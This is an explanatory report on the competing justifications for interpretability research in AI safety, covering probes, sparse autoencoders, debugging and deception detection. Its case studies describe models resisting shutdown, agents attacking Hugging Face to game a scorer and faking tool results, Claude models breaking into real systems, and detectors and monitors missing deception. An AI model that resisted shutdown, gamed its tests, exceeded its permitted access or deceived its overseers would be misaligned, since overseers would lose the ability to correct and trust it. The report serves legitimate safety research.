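# Why do interpretability research? The competing justifications in AI safety

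## What interpretability research does and the reasons given for it

Interpretability, often called transparency in older writing, is research that explains a trained AI model's behaviour by examining its internal workings. The models are mostly neural networks, and now mainly the large language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many researchers do this work for AI safety, because they think advanced AI could cause enormous harm and that nobody can rule this out while the systems remain opaque. They disagree about how explaining a model would help people reduce that risk. Each answer is a justification, or theory of impact, which is a causal account of how the research would lower the risk.

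### Why a trained network is hard to read

When ordinary software goes wrong, a programmer can read the source code, because a person wrote it. A neural network's behaviour depends instead on its weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large language model) that it uses to turn an input into an output. Developers don't write the weights themselves. They choose the network's layout, the data and the objective, and an automatic procedure then repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve performance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues, says that developers specify how models learn but not what they learn.

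Neural networks can learn odd methods. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) collects some examples. A small network trained to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) learned a method that uses Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, and researchers understood the method only in retrospect. Image models have identified fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them up. A test set full of anglers' photographs would never expose this reliance on fingers, which illustrates the basic worry about black-box methods, those that use only a model's inputs and outputs. White-box methods also use its internals.

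### Activations, features and circuits

A network's weights stay fixed once training ends, but its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, change with the input. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer reads a list of numbers for every word or word fragment, computes something from it, and updates the list by adding the result to it. Researchers write this list as a vector, $h$, and think of it as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

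Reading $h$ one entry, or "neuron", at a time mostly fails, because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties than it has dimensions by giving each property its own direction in the space and letting the directions overlap slightly. The overlap causes little interference as long as few properties are active at once. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, since neurons can respond to several things for other reasons.

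Those properties are called features. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) defines a feature as an interpretable property of the input that a model represents, such as "past tense" or "character names". Barez and colleagues define it more strictly, as a structure in the space of activations that predicts the presence of a concept and also causally affects what the model does with it. Many results depend on features, but the field has not settled on a definition, and Sharkey and colleagues concede that satisfying formal definitions remain elusive.

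A circuit is a group of features or network components that interact to produce a specific behaviour. The standard example is the induction circuit, in which two components work together to continue a repeated pattern. If "A B" appeared earlier in the text and "A" appears again, the circuit makes the network more likely to predict "B". Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that looks for circuits and similar structures to try to identify, at the level of components, the algorithms a network has learned.

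### Three tools

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect some property. Suppose the property is dishonesty. The researcher runs the model on answers already labelled honest or dishonest, records $h$ for each, and fits a vector $w$ and a number $b$ so that the following score comes out high for dishonest answers and low for honest ones:

$$\text{score} = w \cdot h + b$$

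The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. In a toy case with three entries, $h = (2, -1, 0.5)$, $w = (1, 0, 2)$ and $b = -1$ give a score of $2 + 0 + 1 - 1 = 2$. With a threshold at zero, the probe flags the answer.

An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it. The probe may also be detecting something that merely correlates with dishonesty in the training examples. As one safeguard, Barez and colleagues describe training the same kind of probe on random labels. If that probe does nearly as well, the original probe's accuracy on the real labels means little.

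The second tool changes the model's behaviour. A steering vector, $v$, is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from the activations while the model runs:

$$h' = h - \alpha v$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength, with positive values pushing the model away from the behaviour and negative values pushing it towards the behaviour. A common way to compute $v$ is to take the average activations over prompts that the model refuses and subtract the average over prompts it complies with. The model then refuses less often when this vector is subtracted from its activations and more often when it is added.

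Researchers can also use steering to test whether a model uses the information a probe detects. If $\alpha$ equals $(h \cdot v)/\lVert v \rVert^2$, the subtraction removes exactly the part of $h$ that lies along $v$. Researchers can replace $v$ with the probe's own $w$, which removes what the probe was reading, and see whether the model's performance drops. If it does, the model was probably relying on that information, though the deletion may have removed something else too. If nothing changes, the test is inconclusive, because the model may keep a second copy elsewhere. Even a steering vector that works well shows only that the direction influences the behaviour, not how the model produces it.

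Both tools share a limitation, which is that somebody has to think of the property first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no such list. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large stock:

$$h = z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_n d_n + \varepsilon$$

The $d_i$ are the learned directions, the $z_i$ measure how strongly each one is present, and $\varepsilon$ is the error, whatever the sum fails to capture. There are usually several times as many directions as $h$ has entries, but for any one input nearly all the $z_i$ are zero; that is the "sparse" part. Training pulls two ways. In the standard version it minimises

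$$\lVert \varepsilon \rVert^2 + \lambda \,(|z_1| + |z_2| + \dots + |z_n|)$$

so the SAE pays for a poor reconstruction and also, at a price of $\lambda$, for every direction it brings in. Afterwards a person, or another language model, reads the passages on which each direction is most active and proposes a label. The label is a guess until someone tests it, for instance by steering along the direction. And anything that ends up in $\varepsilon$ is invisible to a person who reads only the labels. To judge how much that matters, researchers put the reconstruction back into the model in place of the real activations and measure how much worse it performs.

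### Deceptive alignment, timelines and takeoff

Deceptive alignment is when a model behaves well under observation in order to pursue other goals later. A chatbot that flatters its users or invents a citation is misbehaving, but it is not deceptively aligned unless its good behaviour elsewhere serves some further aim. The idea matters to nearly every justification for interpretability research because a deceptively aligned model and a trustworthy one could give identical answers on every test their developers run. Any difference between them would then be in their internal workings.

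People often confuse timelines with takeoff. Timelines are estimates of how long it will be until AI matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Takeoff is the pace at which AI improves once it is near that level. Someone could expect human-level AI in forty years followed by a leap within weeks, or in three years followed by a decade of slow improvement. Timelines determine how many years of research can happen before AI reaches that level, while takeoff affects whether methods developed on one generation of models will still apply to the next.

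### How the reasons came to be listed

The first influential list of reasons for interpretability research appeared in Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019). The post reported the opinions of Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI at the time, on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can do. Hubinger warned that the post was his own interpretation of Olah's views. It lists four benefits of interpretability, in Olah's order of importance.

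The first use is auditing. Before deploying a model, developers can inspect what it learned, and if they find something dangerous, they can discard the model and try again. Hubinger calls this a "mulligan", after the free second shot in golf. Olah's team practised with an auditing game, in which one person plants a flaw in a model and another must find it. For example, the first person might alter an image classifier so that it labels any picture with both a cat and a dog as a rifle. The second must then identify the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the model's errors.

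The second benefit is deliberate design. People who understand why their models work could build them on purpose instead of by trial and error. Olah compared present practice to building bridges by piling up wood, where people who have seen no other method don't notice that structural analysis is missing. The third benefit is feedback on process, where training rewards a model for how it reached an answer as well as for the answer. The last is what Olah calls microscope AI. Developers would train a model to predict things, study what it had learned, and act on that knowledge themselves, without letting the model act in the world. Olah thought microscope AI was unlikely to compete with agents (systems that take actions on their own) and was mostly betting on the other three benefits.

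A 2021 essay for readers who give great weight to the long-term future gave four reasons for interpretability research that only partly overlap with Olah's. Understanding current systems might reduce uncertainty about AI timelines. Inspecting a model's internals seemed necessary to guard against misbehaviour that nobody had designed in, since adversarial training (searching for inputs that make a model fail, then training on them) is not guaranteed to find every failure. Exact transparency, if achieved, would let developers shut a model down while it was still acquiring a dangerous skill. The work might also be useful even if advanced AI turned out well by default, which the essay's author thought fairly likely.

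Neel Nanda's *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022) gathers 19 arguments he had heard, several of them from Hubinger's post. Nanda, then at Anthropic, later said he wrote it in one to three hours. The list separates auditing for deception from auditing in general because he considers catching deception a much less demanding goal. It also includes reasons that depend on how other people use or respond to the research: rival developers who could inspect each other's systems might trust each other more, regulators could write better rules, and a clear example of a deceptive model might persuade sceptics or help to coordinate a slowdown.

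Nanda had a small discussion group score the items. Speeding up other alignment research (work on getting AI systems to do what people intend) scored highest, followed by auditing for deception. Microscope AI, regulation and cooperation between developers were the bottom three. Nanda rightly warned readers not to take the scores seriously, but the reasons that depend on outsiders did notably badly. The list drew a long rebuttal in 2023, and Nanda largely sided with the rebuttal's critics.

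*Impact stories for model internals* (2023), a workshop exercise, sorts 11 such stories by how much human understanding each requires, how complete an account of the model it requires, and whether the job needs internals at all. Some require no human understanding. For example, a monitor might flag that a model is producing an answer through an unusual internal process, without anyone knowing what that process is.

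The table groups the items on these lists into six justifications. The last column applies the exercise's first two criteria, and its entries are rough.

| Justification | Question it answers | How much understanding it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Why did this model misbehave, and what would fix it? | Partial: enough to find and change the cause of one fault |
| Detecting deception | Is the model hiding goals or knowledge from its overseers? | A reliable signal; a human explanation of the signal is optional |
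| Verification | Can a developer show itself, a regulator or a rival that the model is safe? | The most: close to complete, because the claim is that something is absent |
| Forecasting | What will later systems be able to do, and will new abilities arrive suddenly? | Principles that hold across models, without a full account of any one |
| Shaping training | Can training favour good reasoning as well as good answers? | Possibly little, if the tool survives being part of training |
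| Learning from the model | What has the model discovered that people could use without deploying it as an agent? | Deep, but only of the part that holds the useful knowledge |

This report groups regulation and cooperation between developers under verification, because both depend on one party showing another what is inside a model. It places deliberate design under shaping training, though the fit is imperfect. It leaves Nanda's item that begins "Idk man, do we even need a theory of impact?" unclassified.

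### Why the reasons compete

Progress on one of these is to some extent progress on all of them, since they share tools, but the amounts of understanding in the last column differ a great deal. *Impact stories for model internals* points out that finding a dangerous capability is useful even when the method is hacky, whereas failing to find one is reassuring only after an extremely thorough search. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly says that interpretability could help to discover a system's properties or, "if thorough enough", help to build a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

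The justification a researcher believes in affects the work they do. The strongest form of verification calls for ambitious interpretability, which aims to reverse-engineer a network almost completely. Debugging fits better with pragmatic interpretability, which aims to solve specific safety problems with partial understanding and is tested on measurable tasks. Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved toward this approach in 2025. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging the whole field partly by the decisions its findings lead people to make outside interpretability. A researcher halfway to a complete account of a small network would do poorly by that measure, perhaps for years, but might still be doing the work verification needs.

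Two of the justifications can also conflict. If developers train a model to pass a deception detector, it may learn to pass while still deceiving them, and auditors can then no longer rely on the detector. Nanda favoured keeping interpretability for auditing finished models, while others in his group preferred to use it during training.

The deadlines differ too. Debugging can help with models that already exist. A forecast has to come early enough for someone to act on it before the system it describes is built. Verification has to be ready when a developer first wants to deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm, and a method that is only two-thirds finished then may be of very little use. Learning from models instead of deploying agents requires good tools and enough restraint among competitors to leave the agents unbuilt. Hubinger thought this approach might be possible for quite some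 time if the largest AI coalition had a strong lead over the next.

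## Debugging: finding out why a model misbehaves

People who defend interpretability as debugging think developers can use it to find out why a model misbehaves. Developers can change something and see whether the misbehaviour stops without knowing its cause, but knowing the cause lets them target it and guess where else it would do damage.

### Fixing a fault at its cause

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI writing in a personal capacity, made this case in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares two ways of finding a bug in ordinary software. A programmer can add print statements, which display a variable's value as the program runs. The programmer learns one small thing from each run, and the resulting picture is often confusing or wrong. A programmer with a debugger can instead pause the program and inspect its state, and may notice all at once that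 several assumptions were false, including some nobody had thought to question. Gao thinks testing a model from outside is like using print statements. Such testing works worst when two explanations predict the same behaviour, for example when one of them is that the model is scheming.

Gao also argues that repairs made without understanding are brittle. A developer who retrains a model until some bad behaviour stops has little idea when it will return, much like a programmer who toggles vaguely relevant settings until a program works. This matters more if advanced AI turns out very different from current models, as Gao expects, because the repair then has to keep working through changes that nobody has tested. Someone who knows why a safety method works can at least say which changes might stop it from working.

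*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* extends the argument from repairing models to designing them deliberately. Engineers who understand why a design works should also have a much better idea of how it fails. Olah also hoped that partly understanding models would make the remaining ignorance look alarming, which is the point of his comparison with bridges. He accepted that people who can design better models on purpose will also build more capable ones sooner, but he was willing to bet that the gain for safety would outweigh this. He expected neither the safety gain nor the faster progress if automated search over designs turned out to work better than understanding.

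Goodfire, an interpretability company with a commercial interest in the field, has put forward both ideas more recently. Its "intentional design" would use interpretability to steer training. Its debugging example is the version of ChatGPT that flattered users excessively. OpenAI's expert testers had said before release that the model felt "off", and Goodfire argues that good debugging tools might have let them investigate this vague impression. That may be true, but a lack of tools doesn't explain why OpenAI released the model despite the testers' concern.

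Nobody has a debugger of Gao's kind for a frontier model. The circuits he offers as evidence of progress come from models that his team trained from scratch to be easier to interpret. He concedes that this method can't scale to the largest models, though he expects its lessons to help. One reply under his post objected that a plan for debugging would look quite different from a plan for full understanding, and a later section covers that dispute.

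### Scheming or confused

Google DeepMind's interpretability team defends a narrower version, which it calls the science of misalignment. Suppose a frontier model puts a security hole into the code that monitors AI systems. It may have done this maliciously or misunderstood what it was supposed to write. If it was scheming, the developer should raise the alarm and fix the problem comprehensively, which could be very expensive. If it was confused, an ordinary fix will do, and an alarm would waste credibility the developer may need later.

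The people who approve drastic action will want good evidence. That's easy to provide when a model misbehaves constantly. But a model that schemes while avoiding detection might cause harm only occasionally, and each harmful act could look like a mistake.

The DeepMind team considers debugging more tractable than proving that a model is aligned, with good reason. A proof of alignment has to cover every situation the model might meet, so one overlooked situation or internal mechanism can overturn it. Someone investigating a single incident knows the input and the action, and has a short list of possible explanations. A partial understanding of the model may be enough to tell which explanation the evidence favours. This suits interpretability tools, which the team describes as good at producing qualitative insights, including unexpected ones, but weak at being complete or precise. Finding an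 innocent explanation for one incident is little evidence about the next.

The team does not limit itself to activations. Most interpretability methods analyse a single pass through the network, which produces one word or word fragment, while a model that reasons at length may write thousands before it acts. One technique the team recommends therefore treats the sentences of the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer) as the steps of the computation. To measure how much a sentence $s$ mattered, researchers cut the text just before it, let the model finish 100 times, and count how often it reaches a given answer. They then do the same with the text cut just after the sentence:

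$$\text{importance}(s) = P(\text{answer} \mid \text{text through } s) - P(\text{answer} \mid \text{text before } s)$$

If the model reached the answer in 40 of 100 runs without the sentence and 85 of 100 with it, the sentence's importance would be 0.45. The researchers need to be able to restart the model from a chosen point, but they don't need access to its activations.

### The shutdown-resistance case

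The DeepMind team tried out the science of misalignment on a puzzle from Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. Palisade had built an environment in which a model works on simple maths problems and learns that its machine may shut down before it finishes. Some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism and kept working.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) compares two explanations for the resistance to shutdown. The models might have ignored their instructions to preserve themselves, or they might have seen a conflict between finishing the problems and allowing the shutdown, and wrongly decided that finishing mattered more. Changing the prompt can help distinguish these explanations. Telling the model which instruction takes priority should end the resistance if the model had misjudged this, but there is much less reason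 to expect this to work if the model is resisting because it wants to survive.

The investigators first read the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, wrote before it acted. They found that it was resisting shutdown in a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be its main goal. When they stated in the prompt that complying with shutdown took priority, the model stopped resisting.

Neither step used the model's internals. The team says it reached its diagnosis by reading the model's chain of thought and tested it with a few words in the prompt. Anyone who can run the model and see its chain of thought has access to both. So an interpretability team made its first attempt at the science of misalignment with black-box methods. The investigation was good, but it is weak evidence for the value of looking inside models.

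The diagnosis is convincing for Gemini 2.5 Pro in this environment but less so beyond it. Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, which reduced resistance in OpenAI's reasoning models but did not eliminate it. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026) covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Resistance varied with the strength and clarity of the instruction to allow shutdown, as the ambiguity explanation predicts. But the models were consistently less likely to obey that instruction when it appeared in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions, than in the user's message. If the models were only unsure which instruction ranked higher, one would expect the opposite, so there seems to be another cause that neither explanation identifies.

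A one-week replication published by BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, leaves open whether the behaviour would return, even with DeepMind's clarified prompt, if the stakes were higher or the shutdown looked like a system fault. This matters because a model that removes an obstacle to finishing its task is following reasoning that applies to almost any goal. The clarified prompt gives the model a reason to stop in this case, but it doesn't show what a model would do if training had given it a goal that no prompt mentions.

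### Features behind emergent misalignment

A better example of debugging with internals comes from emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour after narrow fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model to a task). For instance, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may start giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. A test for insecure code would not reveal this, and the reason is not obvious from the fine-tuning data.

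In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers looked for the reason by comparing a model before and after the fine-tuning, using a sparse autoencoder, the tool that breaks activations into labelled directions. Several of the directions that had changed appeared to represent kinds of character, and one, which they called a "toxic persona", controlled the misbehaviour most strongly. Steering the original model towards this direction made it misbehave, and steering a misaligned model away from it reduced the misbehaviour. How active the direction was also helped predict which fine-tuned models would be misaligned. The steering results show that the direction has a causal effect on the misbehaviour, but they don't explain how the network turns it into a malicious answer.

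The researchers also found that further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored the model's good behaviour. A developer could do this without knowing about the feature, so the work doesn't show that finding the cause leads to a better fix. Finding the feature did provide an explanation and a possible warning signal, which is useful if the misbehaviour is too rare for ordinary tests to catch.

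Google DeepMind proposes a harder test of whether using a model's internals can help fix its misbehaviour. Researchers would have to change what a model learns from fine-tuning without changing the data or the training objective, for example by preventing a narrow fault from spreading to other behaviour. The team is optimistic about methods that nudge a model towards one solution over another. It also warns that these methods would require developers to alter their standard training systems, which they would probably do only for a large benefit.

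### How investigators studied the 2026 incidents

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The attack gave investigators a strong reason to ask why a model did harm. The independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation.

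The investigators worked mainly from more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted to one another, and about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought. Neither source contains activations. The investigators also could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it, encrypted it and withdrawn it from research use. They therefore could not do white-box work on that model, or test explanations by rerunning it with small changes, as DeepMind had done for shutdown resistance.

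The text was still informative. Many agents had received tasks that the benchmark's developers had unintentionally made impossible, and looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Agents wrote that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in because they thought it would help the group's research and because they tended to help their peers. This behavior fits poorly into DeepMind's choice between scheming and confusion, because the agents knew they were breaking the rules but did so to pass a test.

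A researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they were inclined to help peers. Someone trying to debug the model would mainly want to know how the behaviour arose in training and how to address it, but the agreement with OpenAI excluded both questions, so METR did not investigate them.

The investigation also exposed weaknesses in relying on text. Agents had faked some tool results in roughly 7% of the transcripts, though every case the investigators found was a small, obvious test. The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they delegated most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that was also behind about 5% of the agents. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The investigators said they could not rule out deception by their AI analysts.

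Anthropic used model internals when it investigated its own incidents. In July 2026 it disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that everything around them was simulated. In September it revised this diagnosis and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's statements alone. It now attributed the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in a way that justifies carrying on.

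The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. The table gives some of the evidence on which Anthropic based its revised view.

| What the investigators did | Used internals? | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Read the model's reasoning from the incident | No | It clearly treated incoming evidence as real in about 1% of its actions |
| Showed each tool result, without its context, to separate copies of the model | No | The copies judged 79% of the results likely to come from real systems |
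| Edited the transcript to look more real, then reran the model from a point just before it committed to the harmful plan | No | It acknowledged that the target might be real far more often (88% against about 11%), but went outside its permitted environment about as often as before |
| Measured how closely activations resembled those that usually precede words of doubt | Yes | Such signals appeared at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the setting simulated, against 8.2% in a matched comparison |
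| Used a tool that translates activations into short written explanations | Yes | In 44 of 234 actions that mentioned a simulation, the explanations indicated that the setting was real |

The white-box results support the same conclusion as the others, but they are much weaker evidence. Anthropic calls them inconclusive on their own. The translation tool can produce false explanations, and some of its explanations can be read as harmless. For example, "building a justification for continuing" may merely describe a text in which the model gives its reasons for continuing.

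A similar analysis of another Claude model found signs of rationalisation in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it would not attack real targets and then carried on. Anthropic found no reliable sign of it in answers where the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped. How useful those answers are as a control depends on how many there were. If they were only the 15 left over from the same set of 225, a tool that flagged 5% of answers at random would have had about a 50% chance of flagging none of them.

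Anthropic's investigators trusted the chain of thought and the answers to follow-up questions most, reasoning that researchers have the most experience interpreting these. They had more doubts about the reruns and the white-box results. But the comparison between 1% and 79% undermines the July diagnosis more than anything in the last two rows of the table does, and it required no access to activations.

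### Whether prompts and better data are enough

*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), the long rebuttal to Nanda's list, argues more generally that whatever someone wants to do with interpretability, it is probably better to do it without. Google DeepMind accepts much of this argument when the goal is to fix a model, and calls "just get better data" an extremely strong baseline that any method based on model internals has to beat.

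The repairs made so far support the objectors. A clearer prompt stopped Gemini's resistance to shutdown, and a few hundred examples reversed emergent misalignment. Anthropic searched its models and training data as far back as the Claude 4 series and found no single root cause for the biased reasoning, which did not become more common during the training runs it examined. Yet biased reasoning fell on a held-out test when Anthropic added more alignment training exercises, so the repair seems to have worked even though the cause remains unknown.

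Gao's argument about brittleness applies here because it is uncertain whether the problem has been fixed. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident and ran newer models in it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is cautious about concluding that they would avoid the harmful action in a real environment. If developers knew what caused the biased reasoning, they could check whether the cause was gone. Without that knowledge, they can run more simulations, but the model may correctly recognise each one as a simulation.

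Written reasoning can also mislead whoever relies on it. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads chains of thought after the event, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's staff had reached much the same conclusion in July. A tool that could reliably read how a model internally assesses its situation would have been valuable both times. The tools Anthropic had in September could give only a weak hint, after other methods had already given investigators good reason to be suspicious.

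The objection is therefore strong against using interpretability to fix faults, but weaker against using it to diagnose them. Even the case for diagnosis rests more on what better tools might do than on what current tools have done. That case would look much stronger if, after an incident, researchers used a model's internals to find a cause that transcripts and reruns had missed, and then fixed the fault by targeting that cause where retraining had failed.

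## Detecting deception and hidden goals

Debugging starts after someone notices that a model has misbehaved. A deceptively aligned model might show its developers no sign of a problem until it was too late. Many researchers think interpretability is the best hope of catching such a model beforehand, and some have thought it the only hope.

### The argument that developers must look inside

The argument has five steps:

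1. A capable model could end up with goals its developers did not intend, and could also work out when they are testing it.
2. Such a model would do best by behaving well during tests and pursuing its own goals later.
3. Its test results would then match those of an aligned model, one that really has the intended goals, so no test of behaviour could separate the two.
4. The two models still differ in how they compute their answers, so the difference must be somewhere in their internals.
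5. People can learn to find that difference, because a model would have much more trouble faking its internal processing than its answers.

The 2021 essay mentioned earlier reached a similar conclusion by elimination. It considered adversarial training, which can miss failures, and formal verification, which proves things about a model's behaviour over a whole set of inputs. Verification requires a description of that set, which looks very hard to produce for a system that can receive almost anything. The remaining option was to look inside the model. The essay acknowledged that this argument was not a proof, since it rested only on a failure to imagine another option.

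People have denied every one of these steps. Current models may not have any strategic deception to detect. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) define strategic deception as systematic attempts to make someone believe a falsehood in order to achieve something, and they think it quite possible that today's models never do this in natural settings. That possibility makes the problem less urgent, but the argument was always mainly about more capable models.

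For test results to match, the deceptive model would have to recognise every test, including the disguised ones, and never slip. Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, lists ways to make this harder. Developers can question many copies of a model that cannot coordinate, and look for inconsistencies. They can edit its chain of thought so that it seems to have already concluded that nobody is testing it. They can also set up honeypots, situations that tempt a model to reveal its goals.

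For now, researchers can often detect deception by reading a model's chain of thought. Smith and colleagues say that models which deceive strategically today reliably put the intention into words, and struggle to carry out complex actions when they don't. A more capable model might not need to write its plan down, or might realise that it shouldn't. One reply to Nanda's post argues that readable reasoning may well be missing from the systems people most need to control.

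Models that behave differently must differ internally, but the difference need not take any particular form. Smith and colleagues imagine a model that is just an enormous table of stored answers, some of them deceptive. The table would store the deceptive answers in the same way as the others. Their more realistic example is a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves away and opens a line of attack for another. The program may have no internal representation of a discovered attack, because each one results from searching through possible moves. If deception resulted from general planning ability in the same way, there might be no "deception feature" to find.

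The remaining argument is that a model's internals are harder to fake than its outputs. Nanda used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. He now thinks this argument applies a double standard, because it takes the flaws of black-box methods seriously but assumes that interpretability has none as deep. Another reply under his post defends part of the asymmetry, arguing that companies work hard to make chatbots sound friendly, so a commercial model's internals may be more faithful than its answers. This is a good reason to study internals as well as outputs, but it doesn't show that only interpretability can work. Developers can also train a model, deliberately or not, in ways that make a detector miss its deception.

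So the argument supports the claim that interpretability is useful much better than the claim that it is necessary. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* denies even the weaker claim, claiming that other methods are probably better against deceptive alignment.

### Auditing games with a planted goal

In the 2019 auditing game, which used mislabelled cats and dogs, Olah's team wanted methods that would find the flaw reliably rather than by luck. Hubinger wrote in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* that auditing before deployment helps as long as the model isn't actively trying to deceive the tools. That condition excludes deceptive alignment, the case people worry about most. Olah hoped that skill at the game would carry over.

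*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., March 2025) studied how to uncover a model's hidden goal. As Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes it, some researchers fine-tuned a model to have such a goal, and others, who hadn't been told what it was, practised extracting it. This setup favours sparse autoencoders over probes, because researchers can't train a probe for a goal they haven't thought of. Google DeepMind has cut back its own work on sparse autoencoders but still considers them good at extracting hidden goals.

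Black-box methods did well too. A reader of Nanda's post cites the same game as evidence of how powerful it can be to write the opening words of a model's answer and let the model continue. The reader also suspects that the result overstates how well black-box methods work, since nobody had tried very hard to make the model's text look innocent.

An auditing game is useful because somebody knows the correct answer and can check the auditors' findings against it. Outside the game, an auditor who finds nothing can't tell whether the model has no hidden goal or the audit missed it. But auditors who know that a model has a hidden goal have an easier task than a developer who has to decide whether there is one. If every model in the game had a hidden goal, a team that always reported one would never be wrong about that. Including some models without hidden goals would let researchers measure false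 positives as well as misses.

It is also hard to be sure what a model has learned from the fine-tuning. Researchers often train a model on invented documents describing a world in which some claim is true, hoping the model will come to believe it. Smith and colleagues point to evidence that this sometimes fails, particularly when the claim is implausible. Fine-tuning a model to lie may likewise give it a habit of saying false things without any goal behind it.

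### How many alarms would be real

Auditing a model takes time, so developers would also like a detector that automatically checks every answer. The usual proposal is a deception probe, which several groups have built, including Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025).

In one of their test settings, which other researchers devised, the model plays a trading bot called Alpha. It receives an inside tip that company policy forbids it to use. If it trades anyway, its boss asks whether it had inside information, giving it a chance to lie.

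Even a probe that does very well on such tests could raise mostly false alarms in use, because honest answers far outnumber deceptive ones. Suppose a probe flags 95% of deceptive answers and only 1% of honest ones, and one answer in 10,000 is deceptive. In a million answers, it would correctly flag 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and wrongly flag 9,999 of the 999,900 honest ones.

$$P(\text{deceptive} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{95}{95 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.0094$$

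Fewer than 1% of the alarms are real. Catching every deceptive answer instead of 95% of them would hardly change this. The false-alarm rate matters far more, and it would have to fall to about one in 10,500 honest answers before half the alarms were real.

Counting all the alarms to judge whether the model as a whole is deceptive doesn't help much. Over the same million answers, a completely honest model would set off about 10,000 alarms and the deceptive one about 10,094. Even if the false alarms were independent, chance alone would typically shift the total by about 100.

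It would help to use the detector where deception is more likely, for example on actions that could do serious damage. If one answer in 100 were deceptive, about half of the same detector's alarms would be real. It would also help to run a second check on whatever the detector flags. A second detector with the same error rates, and errors unrelated to those of the first, would leave about 90 real alarms and 100 false ones. Unrelated errors are hard to get from two probes trained on the same examples, so it may be easier to combine a probe with a method that analyzes the text. Nanda values interpretability partly because its errors may differ from those of other methods.

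### The shortage of confirmed deception

To measure a deception detector's detection and false-alarm rates, researchers need examples of answers that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody has such examples. They attribute beliefs and goals to a model only to the extent that this helps predict its behavior, but the labels are doubtful even in this sense.

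Some apparent deception may be only a reflex. An opossum that plays dead misleads others without a plan, and a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably not trying to make Alice believe anything. If this model is labelled deceptive in a test, a detector that recognised strategic deception perfectly might not flag it, and its score would wrongly fall.

In other cases, the model may be playing a part. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, the model is a secret service agent covering up an incident at an underground facility, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied in the style of a novel, describing its own posture and tone of voice between the lies. MASK would count the answer as dishonest, but an actor who speaks false lines isn't deceiving the audience. When the researchers asked Gemini who had most likely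 written prompts like these, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher. The trading scenario has the same weakness, since the model is playing the part of Alpha.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and Gemini later claimed to be Qwen. They concluded that Gemini was probably mistaken about its identity, and so not lying, because it was very hard to talk Gemini out of the claim. With the MASK characters, by contrast, a simple request to stop roleplaying almost always worked.

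The clearest labels of deception come from chains of thought in which a model writes that it intends to deceive. A detector tested only on these might only be detecting those words. It could score perfectly and still miss a model that deceives without writing anything incriminating, which is the case that makes the model's internals worth examining.

Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can currently show that detectors trained on simple lies generalise well to strategic ones, although such detectors may do so. A developer would want that evidence before delaying a product because of an alarm. Researchers would also need to test a detector on roughly 30,000 answers known to be honest, and see no false alarms, to be reasonably confident that it raises fewer than one false alarm per 10,000 honest answers.

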